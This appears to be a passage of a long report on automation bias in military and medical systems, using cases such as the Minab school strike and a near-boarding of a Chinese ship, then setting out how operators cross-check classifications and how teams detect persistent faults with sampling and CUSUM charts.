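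Those officials described an out-of-date record in which US intelligence listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In 2019, an analyst reviewing possible targets discovered that it was a school and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database that the Pentagon uses to prepare strikes, so the correction never reached military commanders. This account comes from *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (E. Pluribus Unum, 2026), a repost of the Russian broadcaster RT's summary of Bloomberg's June report. RT's summary mentions one analyst, while InoSMI's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of US press coverage, refers to analysts who had known for years.

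It is less clear how staff had adapted. Officials told Bloomberg that at least two databases where analysts recorded remarks were not linked to the official one, and described "significant and longstanding gaps" in how the Pentagon analyses targets. Analysts may have assumed that someone else would transfer their corrections, or may have known that nobody did.

A second Bloomberg report, in September, added to the list of causes. Officials involved in the review said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarised this report in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. Its headline goes further than the evidence, because the officials named AI as one of four factors and the Pentagon had not published any conclusion.

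The US has not even officially acknowledged responsibility. Erfan describes the weapons as two Tomahawk cruise missiles, which neither Iran nor Israel is known to have. But in June, President Trump said he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American.

The role of Maven, the US military's AI-assisted software for combining intelligence and identifying targets, is also unresolved. "Too much reliance on AI" could mean that software proposed the school as a target because it used the old record, in which case even a model that worked perfectly would repeat the error in its data. It could also mean that commanders used software to replace a slower human review that might have caught the mistake. The harm would then come from removing that check, whether or not the software had made a mistake.

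The record was wrong before any operator used it. If the planners could not see the analyst's correction, they did not ignore it, so the stricter definition of automation bias proposed by Jovchevski and colleagues would not apply to them on that basis. It could apply if they had recent images that clearly showed a school and approved the strike anyway. Establishing that would require knowing which images they had, how old the images were, and who looked at them.

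### How far the cases share a pattern

In these cases, somebody may have known about the problem but been unable to reach the people or data that mattered. This explanation fits some of the cases better than others.

| Case | What people already knew | Why it did not lead to a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Encrypted IFF often performed badly | Exercises kept revealing the problem, but a lasting fix lacked support |
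| Guam | The FAA had blocked altitude warnings near the airport | Inspectors recorded it in a category that required no action |
| Fort Totten | B2-304 was bobbing, and circuits could lose trains in the middle | Managers did not see the work order, and technicians did not know about the 2005 test |
| Minab (according to unnamed officials) | The site had become a school | The correction was in a tool with no link to the targeting database |

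The explanation fits Fort Totten well, and it fits Minab if the officials' account is right. At Guam, however, the information reached the agency that could have acted on it, but no rule required anyone to respond. Repeated exercises had already revealed Patriot's IFF problem, which persisted mainly because fixing it was not a priority. Better communication would still have helped the isolated crew in Kuwait, who lacked the Mode 1 codes and a wider picture of the airspace.

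People can also know about a fault without knowing how dangerous it is. Metro staff knew that B2-304 was bobbing, but managers did not think that bobbing affected safety. That belief was understandable, since a circuit that falsely detects a train normally only delays real trains. Engineers had evidence from Rosslyn that circuits could also fail to detect a real train, but the technicians working on B2-304 did not connect the two problems.

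Hindsight makes a warning look more obvious than it was. Investigators start with the accident and work back to the one document that mattered, while the people involved had to pick it out from all their other paperwork. The difficulty varied greatly. The work order for B2-304 was one of only ten open orders for corrective maintenance on its line, so a manager could have reviewed them all in a morning. For Minab, nobody has said publicly how many other corrections were in unconnected databases, or how many of those were right.

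Much of the literature relies on cases chosen because they ended in disaster, so it cannot show how often tolerated faults do harm. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines the role of human operators through Iran Air 655, two other airliner shootdowns and the Patriot losses. This sample includes no systems in which people tolerated a similar fault for decades without harm.

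The Washington records suggest that long periods without harm are common. The Rosslyn circuit had sometimes failed to detect trains since at least 1988, when the surviving data begin, but the near-collisions came 17 years later. A collision also required a train to stop in the wrong place, so a long period without one can reassure staff while the danger remains.

A better estimate of the risk would start with the faults and then count how many led to accidents. Metro did part of this after the collision, when it tested all its circuits for the stray signal that had caused the failure. It found the signal in both the transmitter and the receiver of 82 circuits. In eight of those circuits, the signal was strong enough to require correction under Metro's own test.

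## How should an operator cross-check a classification before acting?

An operator with a minute to decide can often find a second piece of evidence, even though there is no time to repair a faulty circuit or correct a database. That evidence helps only to the extent that it can be right when the system is wrong. Reading the same label on another screen doesn't check the classification, because both screens show the same system's output.

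### Why checks need to be independent

Suppose two people check every aircraft that a system labels "hostile", and each catches 90% of the harmless ones. If their checks fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss only 10% of 10%, or 1%, of the harmless aircraft.

Now suppose both people consult the same flight schedule, and errors in it cause half of each person's failures. For 5% of false targets, the schedule misleads them both. Their other failures coincide only about 0.3% of the time, so together they pass about 5% of false targets, five times as many as before. In general, if each check passes a share f of false targets and a shared source causes a share s of those failures, two checks together pass

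sf + (1 − s)²f² / (1 − sf)

More checks of the same kind cannot reduce the first term. A third person using the same schedule would leave the total at about 5%, while a third independent check would cut the original 1% to 0.1%.

The next table applies this to the air-defence system over a peaceful sea, with its 19 true and 200 false "hostile" labels. It assumes that each check also passes 95% of real targets and that the operator accepts a label only if every check confirms it.

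| Checks on each label | False labels accepted | True labels accepted | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 19 | 9% |
| One | 20 | 18.1 | 47% |
| Two with a shared source | 10.5 | 17.1 | 62% |
| Two independent | 2 | 17.1 | 90% |

Two independent checks make the label far more trustworthy, but the operator now dismisses about two of the 19 real attackers. Requiring every check to agree works like a stricter threshold, so it suits a decision to fire better than a decision to keep watching.

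A check must also be independent of the system. The Patriot crew's IFF check in Kuwait was not independent, because the computer had already factored in the missing reply. At Minab, if the unnamed officials are right, checking the official database again would have turned up the same naval facility. Keating reports that Palantir, the company behind Maven, has since upgraded the software to review its underlying intelligence again before recommending targets. This could catch a misread record, but it will catch a wrong record only if the review uses a source that does not depend on that record.

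### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. CNN revealed this that September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), which relied on four unnamed sources.

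*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to help write this up in the military's usual report format, which apparently made it look like conventional analysis. Neither the second use of AI nor the report's circulation added independent evidence about the cargo.

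No one caught the mistake until military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. According to the CNN passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials "dug deeper" just before the planned operation and found that the analyst had used AI to generate the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the material.

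Nobody has said publicly what prompted them to look. It could have been a routine final review, one officer's doubts or new information about the ship. It is also unclear what evidence they compared the report with. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

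The safeguard worked, though dangerously late, if a compulsory review caught the error, but the next false report may get through if somebody just happened to ask. Either way, these officials apparently learned of the chatbot's role only at the last moment. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that poor analysts have always failed to question where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source. Anyone who received the report could have asked which manifest entry or intercepted message supported the claim.

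### Judging before seeing the system's answer

Operators can protect their judgment by recording it before they see the system's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes an online experiment in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI was right on 75% of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. These three designs, which the researchers called "cognitive forcing functions", were meant to make people think before accepting an answer.

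| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow wrong AI advice, but they still followed it nearly half the time. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so there was no clear advantage to having people decide before seeing the AI's advice rather than making them wait for it.

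Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right. Judging from the averages, they were correct in those cases about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. The researchers did not report a test of this difference, and it may be due to chance, but people who resist wrong advice may well resist some correct advice too.

An operator who judges a case correctly before seeing the system's classification may still change that judgment after seeing it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to assess the guilt of three defendants from witness testimony. A fictitious AI gave the wrong assessment in the third case. In that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment reached the verdict that the testimony supported, compared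 with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. But once the people who judged first had seen the AI's assessment and could confirm or change their verdict, their accuracy fell to 43%, which was not significantly better than the 34% for people who saw the AI's assessment first.

Only 25 of the 150 adopted the AI's wrong verdict. Another 67 chose "medium" probability of guilt, so doubt was more common than outright acceptance. A first judgment therefore offers limited protection if the operator can overwrite it. It may be more useful if it is kept on record and any disagreement with the AI automatically triggers another check.

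Some procedures let a system change an operator's first judgment in only one direction. Alberdi and colleagues describe breast-screening software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray. Under the rules, a reader who had already decided to call a woman back for tests could not reverse that decision after seeing the marks. The marks could therefore only add recalls, which makes sense when the next step is more testing. The opposite rule would be safer for a decision to fire. An operator could then call off an attack because of the system's classification, but could not justify an attack by the classification alone.

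### A second reviewer who does not know the first verdict

In Skitka's study, pairs of students who watched the same aid made as many errors as individuals. A second person adds more protection if they examine the evidence without knowing what the first person or the system concluded.

The largest test comes from breast screening in England, where two readers examine each woman's X-rays and other readers settle disagreements. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues analysed records of 1.12 million women in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021). At some centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision, and at others the software hid it. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed in an estimated 74.7% of cases if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader did not want to recall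 her, hiding the decision made almost no difference.

When the first reader's decision was hidden from the second reader, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% when it was visible. The study's totals imply about 22 fewer false recalls per 10,000 women, with no significant difference in the number of cancers found. But the centres were not assigned at random. First readers also recalled fewer women at centres that hid their decisions, although they could not see the second reader's decision at any centre. Differences between centres may therefore explain part of the result.

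The effect may be larger in forensic work. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* cites the only empirical study of verification in firearm examinations, in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first conclusion. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status. This shows that the second examiner's agreement often reflected the first examiner's view, though more disagreement does not prove that the second examiner was right.

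Reviewers can make the same mistakes even when they don't know each other's verdicts. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* reports that examiners wrongly rejected 8.8% of true matches. When the same examiners looked at those prints again months later, they repeated 30% of the errors. The researchers estimated that a different examiner would repeat 19%, roughly double the 9% expected if errors were unrelated. An independent examiner is therefore a better check than a second look by the same person, but a weaker one than the 9% figure suggests.

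Letting either of two reviewers raise an alert finds more real targets but produces more false positives, while requiring both to agree reduces both. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 screening X-rays, a second reader called back 612 more women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not. Sending disagreements to a third person lets an organisation treat the hard cases separately.

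*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) recommends that, where resources permit, the person who finds a military target with AI should not also authorise the attack. This separation helps little if the authorising officer sees only the finder's conclusion. Talbert also warns that an AI can filter out alternatives before a commander sees them, so the reviewer needs access to the other possible targets and explanations.

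### Raw data, other sensors and explanations

Operators can check a classification against the raw data, but they need a different sensor to find errors in the data itself. On the Vincennes, reading the altitude directly would have exposed the mistaken reports that the aircraft was descending. To detect a fault in the radar, the crew would have needed a source such as another ship's track.

An operator also needs to know whether the systems used for the cross-check are working. On the night the USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet, sailors were working under an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16, a military data network, were functioning properly, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Link 16 had been down for about three hours. Two friendly jets were labeled "unknown", and observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

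A system's explanation often depends on the same error as its label, even though it can feel like a second source. In *To Trust or to Think*, the AI made mistakes because it failed to recognise an ingredient in the picture. It then gave carbohydrate and flavour figures for replacing the wrong ingredient. Those figures could be accurate without supporting the choice. Every suggestion in the experiment came with an explanation, so the results can't show how much the explanations contributed to the 64% acceptance of wrong advice.

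Other studies have found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Both findings come from the literature summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which tests similar remedies on AI models that review software. An explanation such as "hostile because it is descending" is useful because the operator can check the altitude, whereas "hostile because it matches known threats" gives the operator little to check.

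Even a little extra effort can discourage people from correcting errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Talbert points out that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, people will tend to approve. Designers can make questioning and approving equally easy and put the underlying evidence on the same screen.

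### Alerts that show likelihood

A single label such as "hostile" doesn't show how strong the evidence is. In the air-defence example, a second, stricter threshold could divide the 219 alerts into two grades. If this threshold had a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, about 36 alerts would be "probable", with 16 of them true, and the other 183 would be "possible", with three true. A "probable" alert would have a 44% chance of being right, compared with less than 2% for a "possible" one.

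The operator could then check the 36 stronger alerts first. The lower-grade alerts would still need a quick check, because ignoring them would let three attackers through.

Showing a confidence figure has not reliably helped people spot errors. In *To Trust or to Think*, one group saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was uncertain, but did no better than people who saw only its suggestion and explanation. A high figure can also influence operators before they have looked at the evidence. Talbert therefore suggests showing the recommendation first and the confidence figure only after the operator records a judgment, though he does not report testing this.

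A confidence figure also comes from the system that made the classification. If the developers left out a type of airliner, the system may classify it as a bomber with high confidence. Operators should use the figure to decide which alerts to check first, but should not count it as one of the checks.

### Accountability and training

Holding people accountable for accuracy can make them check more carefully. In another flight experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The effect depends on what people are accountable for. The doctors and judges who followed systems to protect themselves feared being blamed for disagreeing with the system.

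Organisations need to review both wrongly accepted and wrongly dismissed classifications, because punishing only missed targets encourages operators to act on weak alerts, while punishing only attacks on false targets encourages them to dismiss strong ones. It is fairest to judge operators on whether they used the evidence available at the time.

Talbert would require anyone authorising a strike to explain in one sentence why the target meets the criteria at that moment, and to pause if they cannot. This could expose a weak case if the sentence cites independent evidence, but "the system rated it hostile" would only restate the label. Talbert acknowledges that such requirements can become empty rituals, especially where commanders reward speed and punish hesitation.

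Training has a mixed record. In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense because students can learn to question a directive, but nothing prompts them to do so when the aid gives no alert. Wrong advice still lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan who had been trained in AI, though the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

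Letting people experience failures may work better than telling them about failures. Kahn and colleagues quote Lyell and Coiera's finding that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Instructors could use this by inserting realistic errors into exercises. But if an aid fails ten times in a training session and once a year in service, trainees may come to distrust it too much. They need to know the real failure rate and to practise with outputs that are surprising but correct as well as with failures. Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment showed that feedback after each decision can help people make more use of a good aid.

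### What to ask before accepting or dismissing an alert

Most experiments on cross-checking focus on people accepting wrong advice. An operator who looks only for reasons to reject an alert will make the opposite error of dismissing correct alerts, so operators should question a dismissal as carefully as an acceptance.

| Before accepting | Before dismissing |
|---|---|
| What would I expect to see if this were harmless, and have I looked? | What would I expect to see if this were real, and have I looked? |
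| What evidence do I have that the system did not use? | Is this the known fault, or does it only resemble it? |
| Is the equipment that would identify a friend working? | Has anyone confirmed that the fault is still there? |
| Did the people who agree with me use their own sources? | Did anyone investigate the earlier alerts, or just log them as false? |

The question about a known fault can change the answer considerably. Suppose interference from a wind farm causes nine in ten of the "hostile" labels that appear in one direction, and real attackers cause the rest. Within two radar sweeps, 95% of the labels caused by interference vanish, compared with 20% of those caused by attackers. Before the operator looks at how long a label lasts, the chance of an attacker is 10%. It falls to about 2% if the label vanishes within two sweeps and rises to 64% if it persists. An operator who blames the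 wind farm in both cases is ignoring the one observation that distinguishes them.

At Fort Totten, cross-checking the alarm could have mattered more than general advice to take alarms seriously, because the circuit's dangerous new fault set off the same category of alarm as its familiar flickering. A useful description of a known fault should therefore include what the fault looks like and which signs would rule it out.

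### When time is short

Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. Simply telling operators to trust or distrust a system in an emergency is therefore not a safe remedy.

A crew can prepare much of a cross-check in advance. Before a shift, they can confirm that IFF and the communication links work, and load the latest codes and flight schedules. They can also agree which independent source to consult for each type of alert, who will consult it, and what result would change the decision. They need a rule for what to do if nobody answers in time. A 20-second check can then consist of one call and one reading.

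Whether those 20 seconds are worth taking depends on the harm that delay could cause. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an aircraft is hostile, and a check gives the right answer 90% of the time in either case. Let h be the chance that the check would leave too little time to stop a real attacker. If both errors are equally bad, the expected costs are:

- act now: 0.70
- ignore the label: 0.30
- check, then follow the result: 0.10 + 0.27h

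Checking is the best choice unless h is above about 74%. But if letting an attacker through is ten times as bad as attacking a harmless aircraft, the expected loss from checking becomes 0.37 + 2.7h, while the expected loss from acting immediately is still 0.70. Checking is then better only if h is below about 12%.

The safe default therefore depends on the situation. Operators should hold when the action is irreversible and waiting does little harm. According to public accounts, the Chinese ship met both conditions, because boarding it risked a war and a cargo ship moves slowly. Nothing public suggests that taking another hour to check the manifest would have let an immediate danger develop.

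When an alert could be serious but the operator cannot resolve it alone, they should contact someone who has a different source of information. The message should state what the operator saw, what the system inferred and what remains unchecked. Otherwise the recipient may repeat the system's classification as fact, and the operator could then mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

Acting immediately makes sense when delay is dangerous and a mistaken response does little harm. Alberdi and colleagues note that pilots have strict instructions to treat every message from their collision-avoidance system as genuine and respond at once. An unnecessary climb is usually far less harmful than a collision. The same reasoning applies to stopping a train when the one ahead has vanished from the display.

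Missile defence is harder, because both delay and a mistaken response can kill people. Talbert accepts that crews must skip some checks when survival depends on seconds, but wants to keep those checks for deliberate strikes. Commanders can still reduce the risk by specifying in advance which threats a crew may engage without confirmation. In Iraq, the tighter criteria that the British board of inquiry wanted might have kept the system from labelling the Tornado a missile.

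## How can a team tell a persistent fault from a run of bad luck?

Cross-checking one alert can show that it was false, but not whether the same error will happen again. A recurring error usually becomes clear only across many alerts, which different operators may have handled on different shifts. At Fort Totten, two crews noticed that circuit B2-304 was bobbing, but only one reported it.

### What to record for each alert

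A team can find such a fault only if it keeps enough information about every alert, including those that operators dismissed.

| What to record | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| The classification and the system's confidence | Whether errors also occur when confidence is high |
| What the operator did, and why | Whether the operator checked a dismissed alert or just assumed it was false |
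| The truth, with how and when someone established it | How many alerts were false |
| Object, place, sensor, date, and software and database versions | Whether false alerts have something in common |
| How many objects the system examined | Whether the system got worse or real targets became rarer |

Establishing whether each alarm was true or false takes the most work. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014), four nurse scientists judged 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms from intensive care against written criteria. For example, an alarm for a stopped heart was false if the patient's blood pressure had not dropped at the same moment. Pairs of raters judged 300 randomly chosen alarms and agreed on 95% of them. Only 15 of the 12,671 alarms remained undecided.

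Version records matter because people can change a system without realising it. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes a Boston hospital's alert that reminded doctors to test two-year-olds for lead and malfunctioned for 850 days. The staff's change log had no entry explaining the fault, and a bug in the automatic log made it impossible to reconstruct the sequence of changes. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find that someone had added conditions about gender and smoking to the rule, apparently by accident. Both conditions were blank, so no child could meet them.

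Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, the log must cover the period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. This minimum does not include whether the match was correct, so a team could not count false positives from it alone.

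### Sampling the dismissed alerts

Investigating every dismissed alert may take too much work, but the team can check a random sample instead of logging them all as false. The team should pick the sample with random numbers, because operators asked to choose will tend to pick the cases they already had doubts about.

If a sample of n dismissed alerts contains no real targets, the team can be 95% confident that real targets make up less than about 3/n of all dismissed alerts. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons for samples above 30. It works because, if 5% of dismissed alerts were real, a sample of 60 would miss all of them only about one time in 20. A sample of 60 with no real targets therefore gives an upper limit of 5%, and a sample of 300 with none gives 1%. Finding one real target among 60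 raises the limit to about 8%.

Finding no real targets in a small sample of dismissed alerts offers little reassurance. If one in eight dismissed alerts is real, a random sample of ten will contain no real ones about a quarter of the time. Even a low percentage can mean many real targets, since 1% of 20,000 dismissed alerts is 200. To find targets that never triggered an alert, the team would have to sample objects that the system classified as harmless.

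### When the truth is late or never arrives

If nobody can establish whether an alert was real, the team should log it as unknown. The team can then calculate the share of false alerts twice, counting the unknown ones first as true and then as false. If 30 alerts include 13 false, 12 true and 5 unknown, between 43% and 60% were false. If the team accepted the system with a false-alert share of 20%, both figures are too high, so the unknown alerts don't change the conclusion. If the range included 20%, the team would need more evidence.

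Some alerts may also take longer to confirm or rule out than others. A real attack can become obvious within minutes, while it may take weeks to establish that a suspicious building was harmless. The latest alerts would then look more accurate than they are, so the team should compare only alerts old enough for either result to have been established.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring them in use. They propose separate tests for changes in the data a system receives and for changes in its accuracy. A team can test the incoming data without knowing the truth about each case. But a change in the data is only a reason to look more closely, because the system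 may handle the new data well. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) similarly argues that harmless shifts should not trigger costly intervention.

### Testing a run of false alerts

Suppose a team accepted a system with 20% of its alerts false, and 13 of the next 30 are false. The team would have expected six. If every alert independently has a 20% chance of being false, the chance of 13 or more is

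P(X ≥ 13) = Σ C(30, k) · 0.2ᵏ · 0.8³⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.003

where the sum runs from k = 13 to k = 30 and C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k alerts out of 30. Bad luck would produce such a run about once in 320 sets of 30 alerts.

The chance that the system is sound also depends on how often systems deteriorate, so it can be much higher than 0.3%. Suppose one system in 20 deteriorates until 40% of its alerts are false, and the rest stay at 20%. Exactly 13 false alerts in 30 are about 62 times as likely from a deteriorated system as from a sound one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this system has deteriorated is about 76%. That is high enough to justify an investigation, but there is still about a one-in-four chance that nothing has changed.

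The 20% figure may be unreliable. If it came from a trial of only 50 alerts, 10 of them false, a test that allows for chance in both samples (Fisher's exact test) gives a probability of about 2.5% instead of 0.3%. A figure from another site may not apply. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that the model's performance in predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, varied considerably across four US health systems.

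### Thirteen alerts from one fault

The calculation also assumes that the 13 errors are independent. If all 13 concern one building that a database wrongly lists as a barracks, they are a single error repeated 13 times. Assuming the other 17 alerts concern 17 different objects, the system has flagged 18 objects and been wrong about one, or less than 6%. Somebody should correct the record, but these alerts give no reason to think the system has become less accurate elsewhere.

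In the intensive-care study, nurses judged 12,671 alarms from 250 patients, and one patient produced 5,725 of them (45%). This patient's heartbeat gave a weak signal in six of the seven available electrode readings but a strong enough one in the seventh. Drew and colleagues argue that software using all seven would have avoided the problem.

This patient alone does not explain why 89% of all the alarms were false. Even if all 5,725 of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. The team would have needed to fix both this patient's false alarms and the wider problem, so it helps to count false alerts separately from the objects that triggered them.

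### Checking after every alert

A team that runs an ordinary test after every new alert will eventually flag a sound system. In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) calculated this risk for medical trials comparing two equally good treatments. A test with a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference on a single look has a 19% chance of doing so at least once in 10 looks at the growing data, 25% in 20 looks and 53% in 1,000. With unlimited looks, a false finding is certain. The team can use a stricter threshold each time (about 1% for 10 looks), but it must choose the number of looks in advance, which is impractical if it will monitor the system for years.

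A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this problem by keeping a running score. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, trace the method to a 1954 paper by Page and apply it to hospital records. For the system with 20% false alerts, it could work as follows:

1. The team chooses the share of false alerts it accepts, here 20%, and a share it wants to detect quickly, say 50%.
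2. It gives each outcome a weight, the logarithm of how much likelier that outcome is at 50% than at 20%. A false alert gets ln(0.5/0.2) = +0.92, and a true one gets ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.47. This is close to a ratio of two to one, so the team can simply add 2 for a false alert and subtract 1 for a true one.
3. Starting from zero, it updates the score after each alert whose truth it knows. The score never goes below zero, so a long run of good results cannot hide a new fault.
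4. When the score reaches a limit that the team has set in advance, the team investigates and then restarts from zero.

Suppose the limit is 8 and seven alerts arrive in this order: false, false, true, false, true, false, false. The score goes to 2, 4, 3, 5, 4, 6 and then 8, so the team would investigate after the seventh alert. The 13 false alerts in 30 would trigger an investigation by the end in any order, because 13 × 2 − 17 = 9, which is above the limit.

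The limit determines how quickly the chart detects a fault and how often it flags a sound system. For these weights, and with independent alerts, the average number of alerts before a flag is:

| Actual share of false alerts | Limit of 8 | Limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 254 | 658 |
| 30% | 55 | 89 |
| 40% | 23 | 32 |
| 50% | 14 | 18 |

Raising the limit from 8 to 10 makes false flags much rarer, but when half of the alerts are false, detecting the fault takes about four more alerts. A small deterioration takes much longer to detect with either limit.

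Rare outcomes also slow detection. Sibanda and Sibanda used data on births at a Bristol hospital to test a chart that tracks how often babies are in poor condition five minutes after birth. Among first-time mothers, the normal rate was 0.6%. With their chosen limit, the chart would need an average of 710 births to detect a 50% rise in the odds, and would give a false signal about once every 1,730 births if nothing had changed. After any signal, they advise first checking that the data are accurate.

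For a one-off decision, such as whether a repaired system is good enough to return to service, a team could use the sequential probability ratio test that Abraham Wald described in 1945. It adds up the same weights but lets the score go below zero. The team rejects the system if the score reaches an upper limit, accepts it if the score reaches a lower limit, and otherwise keeps collecting alerts. Reaching a decision can take a long time if the true rate lies between the two rates that the test compares.

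### What the pattern suggests

A flag shows that something has probably changed, but not what. To find the cause, the team can sort the false alerts by object, sensor and date.

| Where false alerts cluster | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| One object or place | A wrong or outdated record, or an object the system misreads | Look at the object using a source that does not depend on the record |
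| One sensor | A hardware fault or a poor location | Compare another sensor's readings of the same objects |
| After a certain date | A change in software or data, or a shift in the base rate | Compare the change log with the number of false alerts per harmless object |

A team needs to compare the number of false alerts from each source with that source's total alerts. If one sensor produced 20 of the 30 alerts, chance alone would give it about nine of the 13 false ones. Overall averages can also hide a cluster of false alerts. Dolin and colleagues warn of a similar problem in medical AI, where performance can get worse for only some groups of patients.

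Some clusters by date have an obvious cause. After a software upgrade at the Boston hospital, the system produced 1,240,017 alerts when Wright and colleagues would have expected 380,835. Its suggestions for a healthy two-month-old boy included a mammogram. Another spike occurred because a drug-classification service outside the alert software failed after a server restart. The system then advised doctors to prescribe antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, to patients already taking them. Users complained almost at once, but the fault lasted 19 days. A version log therefore needs to cover the outside services and databases a system uses, as well as its own software.

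A change in how common real targets are can look just like a fault. If 20% of a system's alerts are normally false and real targets become a third as common, about 43% of its alerts will be false, even though its hit rate and false-alarm rate have not changed. To tell the difference, the team needs to know how many harmless objects the system examined. If the number of false alerts per 1,000 harmless objects has stayed the same, the system has not become more prone to false alarms, and the more likely explanation is that real targets have become rarer.

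More alerts do not necessarily mean more false ones. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients setting off sepsis alerts each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Many of the extra alerts may therefore have been correct, though the study did not measure accuracy.

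Clusters can also have causes outside the system. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, for patients whose isolation precautions did not match their infection. In April 2023 staff began overriding it far more often, mostly at one site. A technical review found no logic error or software change. The rise coincided with the end of universal masking for COVID-19, and interviews revealed that nurses at the site, many of them new, thought the alert fell outside their job. Because staff can override a correct alert, a team that counted every override as a false positive could have wrongly blamed the system.

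### How readily to flag a system

Each flag takes time to investigate, and a team that monitors many things will get many false flags. If it keeps a separate chart for each of 100 sensors, and each sensor gives 50 alerts a year, a limit of 8 will produce about 20 false flags a year even if every sensor is sound, and a limit of 10 will produce about 8. If most flags lead nowhere, investigators may start to treat them the way operators treat false alarms.

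England's monitoring of hospital deaths gives an idea of how much work alerts can create. According to Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, the system sets its alert threshold at a 0.1% chance of a false alarm over 12 months. Across 122 types of diagnosis and procedure and 154 hospital trusts, this could still mean up to 19 false alarms a year, compared with about 90 alerts in total. Between 2011 and 2013, investigations led to reviews of 3,856 sets of patient notes, and investigations that included such reviews typically took a year.

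Trusts found care they could improve in 69% of the 154 alerts that the regulator pursued, and found only inaccurately coded records in another 14%. They thought failings might have affected patients' outcomes in 25% of cases. The 69% may overstate how well the alerts identified poor care, because reviewers who looked closely at a couple of dozen patients might find something to improve at almost any hospital. Without similar reviews at hospitals that had no alert, it is hard to say how many of these problems a random inspection would have missed.

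A test that requires several errors is unsuitable when a single error can kill. Suppose a team expects one severe error in 10,000 alerts and sees one in the first 100. If its estimate were right, the chance of this would be about 1%, so one error is strong evidence that the estimate was too low. The error may still have been bad luck, but spending staff time on an unnecessary review is better than risking deaths from a second error.

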